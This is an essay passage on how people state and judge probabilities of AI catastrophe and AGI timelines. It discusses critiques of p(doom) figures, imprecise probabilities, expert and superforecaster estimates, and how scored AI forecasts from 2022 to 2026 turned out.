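In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that he and his colleagues earnestly believe AI could kill all humans. He put his own estimate at ">10% within the next decade". The data journalist Amanda Shendruk objected in *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026) that the 10% sounds scientific and lends authority to an otherwise wild claim. The engineer Jake Gold similarly argued in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026) that most non-technical people will take a figure from somebody in Hubinger's position for an expert estimate, even though nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one.

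An estimate of ">10%" is hardly precise, though critics often call such numbers false precision. Friedman's result does not answer Gold, because it concerns people who forecast many events and learned the outcomes. Alexander replies that a probability is not supposed to show how much the speaker knows. A fair coin has a 50% chance of heads, and so does a coin you suspect is biased if you don't know which way. In a conversation, you can ask how much evidence there is, but most people who saw Hubinger's figure in the news could not ask him.

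Leaving out the number would not have solved the problem, though. The same senior researcher at the same company would have been saying "AI could kill all humans!", and readers would have had to guess whether he meant 1% or 60%. People in his position would do better to give the number and admit what it rests on. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, did this when he called a p(doom) of 10% "not unreasonable" and added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate", as Harford reports. Anyone repeating an estimate also has to keep its deadline. Shendruk quoted Hubinger's "within the next decade" correctly but then described it as a greater than 10% chance by 2030, which is much more alarming.

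The objection is stronger when the numbers go into a model. Recht (2026), in *The Doom Franchise*, accuses people who predict an AI catastrophe of using charts and simulations to create "illusory objectivity", and compares them with the computer modellers who forecast disaster from overpopulation in the 1970s. The essay *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation* quotes Alexander's older slogan in favour of made-up statistics. It accepts that people should put their hidden assumptions into numbers, but argues that a model's results are still made up if its inputs were. As with the doctors who guessed the prevalence of breast cancer, a correct calculation does not make up for a bad guess, but stating the inputs lets readers see which guess to dispute.

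Harford also doubts whether p(doom) is the right number to discuss. He retells a story from the strategist Kees van der Heijden about planners at a mainframe manufacturer who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. They had not considered whether people would get that power from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles, so even a perfect forecast would not have helped them. Agreement on p(doom) could be unhelpful in the same way, because it would give the official p in the formula for the safety tests but no idea of r.

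### Numbers from late 2026

Forecasters need precise questions. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes how Alexander tried out an AI forecaster on a project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold. He asked how likely the rate of colds was to fall by half by 2040. Prominent statements about AI are often less precise, and people compare the percentages without checking that they refer to the same thing.

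In November 2026, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" (artificial general intelligence) before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65%, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot*. Two days later, Patel (2026) published *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion in which Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project disagreed about the chance of an intelligence explosion. In such an explosion, AI speeds up AI research so much that it soon surpasses every human expert. Earlier that month, the safety researcher Paul Christiano had also given odds in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026).

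| Person or group | Event | Deadline | Stated chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg | Minimal AGI | Before 2028 | Over 50%, provisionally 65% |
| Erdil | Intelligence explosion giving AI more competent than any human expert | Before 2029 | About 20% |
| Kokotajlo | The same | Before 2029 | Over 50% |
| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government, if nobody slows down | Within a year | 1 in 3 |
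| Shlegeris | Misaligned AI prevents normal life | Within a year | Maybe 20% |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | Over 10% |
| AI forecasters cited by Harford | AI kills about a billion people | By 2050 | Under 5% |

Legg's 65% and Erdil's 20% may not conflict. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, Legg defines minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, which is far short of beating every expert. He did not expect full AGI, which would include achievements such as new scientific theories, until three to six years later. Somebody could accept Legg's 65% and still agree with Erdil that an explosion before 2029 is unlikely.

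Even Erdil's figure depends on the definition. The 20% in the table comes from Patel's summary. In the conversation, Erdil gives 10–20% over the next three years, to late 2029, for a narrower event, a "software-only singularity" that happens without much additional computing power or data.

Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, meaning he thinks it is as likely to come before then as after. He also gives a 20% chance of an explosion before 2029. If an explosion would bring full automation with it, he must give full automation at least a 20% chance of arriving before 2029, and so at most about a 30% chance of arriving between then and 2040. If he had said only that he expected full automation around 2040, readers could not have known that he saw a one-in-five chance of something so drastic within about two years.

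Hubinger and the AI forecasters disagree, even though they estimate the chances of different events with different deadlines. Hubinger gives more than a 10% chance that AI kills everybody within a decade. If that happened, AI would have killed a billion people by 2050, so he must also give that outcome more than 10%, while the forecasters give it less than 5%.

Alexander avoids much of this confusion in *My AI Opinions* by defining each stage before he dates it. One of his quantities is the gap between two stages. At the first, AI can do nine in ten knowledge-work jobs, and at the second it clearly outthinks the greatest living experts in nine fields out of ten. He gives a 25% chance that getting from one to the other will take less than a year, 50% that it will take less than four, and 75% that it will take less than ten. Readers can use such figures against him. One of them, arguing over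 the terms of a bet, multiplied two of Alexander's other estimates and got a 1 in 16 chance that AI would replace half of knowledge-work positions by 2030. (Simple multiplication is right only if the second estimate still holds once the first event has happened.)

Stating probabilities brought the two sides in Patel's debate closer together. Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at 20%, and Kokotajlo put it above 50%. They agreed that the gap was not huge and that society needs a plan in either case. If they had said only "unlikely" and "likely", their views would have sounded contradictory. They also made predictions for 2027 that anyone will be able to check. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year. Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam, and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

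## Objections to single numbers for AI risk, and how AI forecasts have fared

In James's maxim, the choice is between good statistics and bad ones. Someone asked for the chance that AI will wipe out humanity can also give a range, or say that nobody knows and look for policies that make sense whatever the chance is. Some critics of p(doom) think an honest refusal is better than a number that isn't based on anything like baseball's records.

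### Three ways to justify a probability

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this case in July 2024, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They find only three ways a forecaster could convince a sceptic: past cases, a model, or trust in the forecaster's judgement.

A forecaster who argues from past cases needs a reference class, the set of cases she uses to estimate how likely a new event is. Car insurers use accidents among similar drivers, and a different choice of data might change their answer by 20%. The choice is harder for political events. Tetlock pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro, which had no precedent, could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. For AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution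 and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps to estimate whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it, though they admit that political forecasts have the same problem to a lesser degree. Reference classes for AI exist, but they are so remote from it that a forecaster can get almost any answer by choosing among them.

Models work well for estimating the risk from asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can calculate from them how often much larger ones happen. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. Some forecasts of human-level AI assume that it will need about as much computation as a human brain, which is far less certain than anything the asteroid model assumes. Even if that assumption is right, it leaves open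 whether people would keep control of the AI.

The remaining basis for an estimate is judgement, backed by a good record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such a record carries over, since someone who is good at predicting elections would convince nobody by announcing that aliens will land within a year. They also calculate how hard it is to detect errors on rare events with the Brier score. In their example, one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, and a second gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a trillion forecasts to show reliably that the first is better. The second could therefore put a one-in-a-million risk of extinction at 1% without her record looking any worse.

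Narayanan and Kapoor suspect the published numbers are too high, because people who think AI is powerful are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They concede there are also reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk, but leave them out because the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict other people's freedom. A forecaster's hunch, they argue, does not justify such restrictions to the people they affect. This is a reasonable rule for governments, but it is not a reason to think the risk is low.

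### Policies that suit a range of estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies "compatible with a range of possible estimates of AI risk" that help even if the risk is negligible, instead of restricting AI development. They proposed policies such as early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and compulsory reporting of harmful incidents in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025). They call this approach resilience, and they contrasted it with "the false comfort of prediction" in their newsletter of the same name in September 2025.

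In 2026 they defended it against the journalist Derek Thompson in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They argued that keeping powerful AI in few hands would gain at most a few months, because openly available models are only a few months behind the best. They thought governments would do better to spend money on defending hospitals, schools and power grids.

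A reader of the 2024 essay asked how Narayanan and Kapoor know that restrictions are "likely to increase" the risk if nobody can estimate it. The reader also suggested that a good policy should help even if the risk is high. The second point is harder to answer. A policy might work well at any risk from zero to 1% and fail badly at 20%. Calling that policy robust means ignoring the possibility of a 20% risk, which is an implicit estimate of how high the risk could be.

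Most of what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend passes this test, since whistleblower protection is worth having at almost any level of risk. But they also advise governments to promote competition, including through open models, while admitting that this might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. That advice makes sense if such an AI is unlikely or far off, but somebody who gave it a 30% chance of arriving within five years would probably disagree. Here the maxim applies to its critics, who need an estimate but have declined to state one. Their claim about the few months is better because it is explicit and anyone can check it by comparing open models with closed ones.

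### A die with three hidden faces

An imprecise probability is a range, used when the evidence does not justify a single number. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) explains a related method with a six-sided die. You have seen only three of its faces, one with a star and two blank, and you want to estimate the chance of rolling a star.

Suppose you have seen three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, and want to estimate the chance of rolling a star. One reasonable estimate is 1/3, the share of stars among the faces you have seen. The chance must be at least 1/6, because you have seen one star, and could be as high as 4/6, because the three unseen faces might also have stars. Lohn, who works at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls the lower figure Belief and the higher one Plausibility. The gap between them comes from ignorance, and you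 could narrow it by looking at another face.

Suppose a ticket pays $6 if you roll a star. On average it is worth between $1 and $4, so it is worth buying at 50 cents but not at $5, whatever the hidden faces show. At $3, the bounds aren't enough to decide. The single answer of 1/3 makes the ticket worth $2, so you would refuse it, but that answer assumes that the hidden faces are like the ones you have seen.

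The official considering the $2 billion programme of AI safety tests faces the same problem. The programme is worth buying if the chance of disaster is above 0.4%, so she can't decide if all she can say is that the chance lies between 0.1% and 5%. That range would be enough if the tests cost $200 million, since the threshold would be 0.04% and she should buy them, or if they cost $50 billion, since it would be 10% and she should refuse.

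Lohn also uses the method to find out what experts disagree about. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, brought together 22 people with opposing views. A "concerned" group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, and a "skeptical" group put it at 0.12%. Lohn, who gives the figures as 25% and 0.1%, shows that the groups might still agree on how strong the case for catastrophe is. Suppose each expert divides 100 points between evidence for a catastrophe, evidence against it, and ignorance:

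| | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability: for / (for + against) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 0.05 | 0.15 | 99.8 | 25% |
| Skeptical | 0.05 | 49.95 | 50 | 0.1% |

With these figures, the two groups disagree only about how much evidence there is *against* a catastrophe. The figures are hypothetical, since nobody asked the groups to divide up their evidence. But a policymaker would want to know if a 25% estimate rested on almost no evidence.

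The method needs extra judgements, as Lohn shows with two independent experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, their combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 32%. If the remainders count as evidence against a catastrophe, one common rule gives 4.2% and another gives 3%. Lohn admits that no rule is always right, and that Belief and Plausibility are still attempts "to quantify the unknowable".

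### Two outcomes or three

Alexander thinks one number is enough. *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* argues that 50% is correct both for a fair coin and for total ignorance. To illustrate ignorance, he takes a process you know nothing about, sorts its outcomes into two bins, and calls one of them heads without telling you which. He is right that you should say 50%, because swapping the labels would change nothing you know. He then says that anyone with zero knowledge of whether AI can destroy the world should also say 50%. But the labels "AI destroys the world" and "AI doesn't" are not arbitrary, so the same reasoning doesn't apply to them.

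A 50% estimate based only on ignorance depends on how the outcomes are divided. AI might destroy the world, do great harm that humanity survives, or do neither. Someone who knows nothing has no reason to favour any of these three outcomes, so she gives each 1/3. Her estimate of the chance of destruction has then fallen from 50% to 33%, although she has learned nothing. She can't give each outcome 50%, because the total would be 150%.

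The estimate for the die also depends on how you divide up the possibilities. If you consider only whether each of the three hidden faces has a star, and give both possibilities 50%, the chance of rolling a star is (1 + 3 × 1/2) / 6, or 42%. If you treat a star, a moon and nothing as equally likely on each hidden face, the chance is (1 + 3 × 1/3) / 6, or 33%. Lohn's bounds of 1/6 and 4/6 are the same in both cases.

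Alexander gives the good answer that nobody's knowledge is really zero. Most technologies have not destroyed the world, and AI seems more likely to do so than a trivial invention such as a new nutcracker. Without the 50%, his case for stating probabilities still holds, but it then depends on how much such knowledge is worth, which Narayanan and Kapoor dispute.

The two kinds of 50% also differ in practice. After ten heads in a row, a coin you know to be fair still has a 50% chance of heads, while a coin you knew nothing about probably favours heads. The 50% is enough for a single bet placed now, but a government deciding whether to wait for more evidence also needs to know how far that evidence could move its estimate.

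The Violet Hour's *Probabilities, Prioritization, and Bayesian Mindset* suggests that some people should not start with probabilities. A poker player can usefully calculate the odds that an opponent holds a certain hand, but someone who has never heard of card games should first ask what the rules are. The essay treats most forecasts of AI timelines with similar suspicion because it is unclear whether the forecasters have a good enough list of what could happen.

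### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studied the two groups, had earlier run the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider the best exercise of its kind. It ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, according to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Some were experts in fields such as AI and nuclear war, and the others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages, in which participants had an incentive to write arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Nobody can score a forecast of extinction, so the organisers rewarded people for predicting one another's answers.

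These were their estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100:

| Group | A quarter were at or below | Median | A quarter were at or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

Few people changed their minds despite months of argument. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how much probability each group had given to what actually happened with AI:

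| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. A forecast of 2.3% on that question earns a Brier score of 0.95 and a forecast of 8.6% earns 0.84, while a forecast of 50% would have earned 0.25 (lower is better). But the participants overestimated progress in carbon removal. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and the median expert expected 0.60 million, while the true figure was 0.01 million.

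Narayanan and Kapoor had advised anyone who insisted on using the extinction estimates to prefer the superforecasters', because forecasting specialists had done better than domain experts in past research. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate, but the superforecasters did worse on AI. Other contests don't rank the two groups consistently either. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a 2021 contest in which forecasters expected the best score on MATH to be 12.7% by June 2022, and many thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely. Their forecasts were far too low, as were those in a follow-up contest for 2023, but AI experts underestimated progress even more.

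Individual participants in the tournament failed to beat simple rules that predicted either no change or a continuation of current trends, much as experts failed to beat Dawes's crude formulas. Many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which such rules tend to predict well. Taking the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but even the median did not beat the trend rule.

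### Forecasts scored in 2025 and 2026

Forecasters did better on AI in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores the forecasts of 421 survey respondents. Most were early in their careers, and half of all respondents expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Figures in brackets include OpenAI's o3 model, which some respondents knew about when they answered.

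| Quantity | At the time of the survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 55% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
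| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

People who were unusually excited about AI still underestimated its revenue by almost half, and they overestimated how much the public would worry about it. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue.

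Some forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, described superintelligence arriving in 2027. The project's own review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. That figure depends on the method, since averaging the individual predictions gives 75%. If progress continued at 65% of the predicted pace, the scenario's leap to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029.

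Expert panels have again underestimated how fast AI would progress in mathematics. In August and September 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), another project of the Forecasting Research Institute, asked 277 experts and 58 superforecasters when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems of which mathematicians had solved one in 25 years. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the experts' median probability was 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. In September 2026, as Live Science reported, OpenAI published a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, found by about 10,000 AI agents.

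One event forecast at 10% proves little, since one in ten such events should happen. Some of the forecasts were also low partly because the prize rules require a wait of at least two years after publication. Still, the miss fits the Olympiad result, and people know about both misses because somebody had written down a number. The president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from contributing anything serious. That looks wrong too, but it has no deadline, so nobody can work out how wrong it was. A student who chose a career in 2022 on the unspoken assumption that machines would not do hard mathematics for decades made a bigger mistake than the superforecasters did, but nobody recorded it.

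Being able to score explicit estimates is a real advantage, but the scores arrive late. A government that had planned around the superforecasters' 2.3% would have planned badly, and the scoring in 2025 would not have helped it. Forecasters can use the results next time, as the *AI 2027* team did when it lengthened its timelines. LEAP's participants have also changed their forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that after nine months both experts and superforecasters had raised the odds that AI will matter as much as the most important technologies in history.

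### Short-range accuracy and extinction

The tournament's organisers found that the correlations between accuracy on the 38 questions and estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero. If the most accurate forecasters had agreed about extinction, their view would have deserved extra weight. In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected machines to outdo all workers by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected it later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls the use of track records for long-range questions "an open problem".

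The superforecasters' mistakes about AI progress might seem to show that their extinction estimate is too low as well. A rough calculation suggests that the effect is small. If only AGI could cause extinction, then

P(extinction by 2100) = P(AGI by 2100) × P(extinction by 2100, if AGI arrives)

*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the superforecasters gave roughly a 75% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2100 that AGI exists. Their 0.38% estimate for extinction therefore implies a chance of about 0.5% if AGI arrives, which is still only a sixth of the AI experts' 3%. Most of the gap must come from what the two groups think would happen after AGI arrives, and a score on a mathematics test is little evidence about that. The calculation does not account for how soon AGI arrives. If it comes decades sooner than the superforecasters expected, people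 will have less time to make it safe, and the 0.5% should go up.

Participants in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a 2026 wave of the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP, answered many of the questions separately for different scenarios of AI progress. This makes it possible to separate disagreements about how fast AI will progress from disagreements about how dangerous it will be. The next batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030, including whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters put the probability of that at 1% and the experts put it at 9%.
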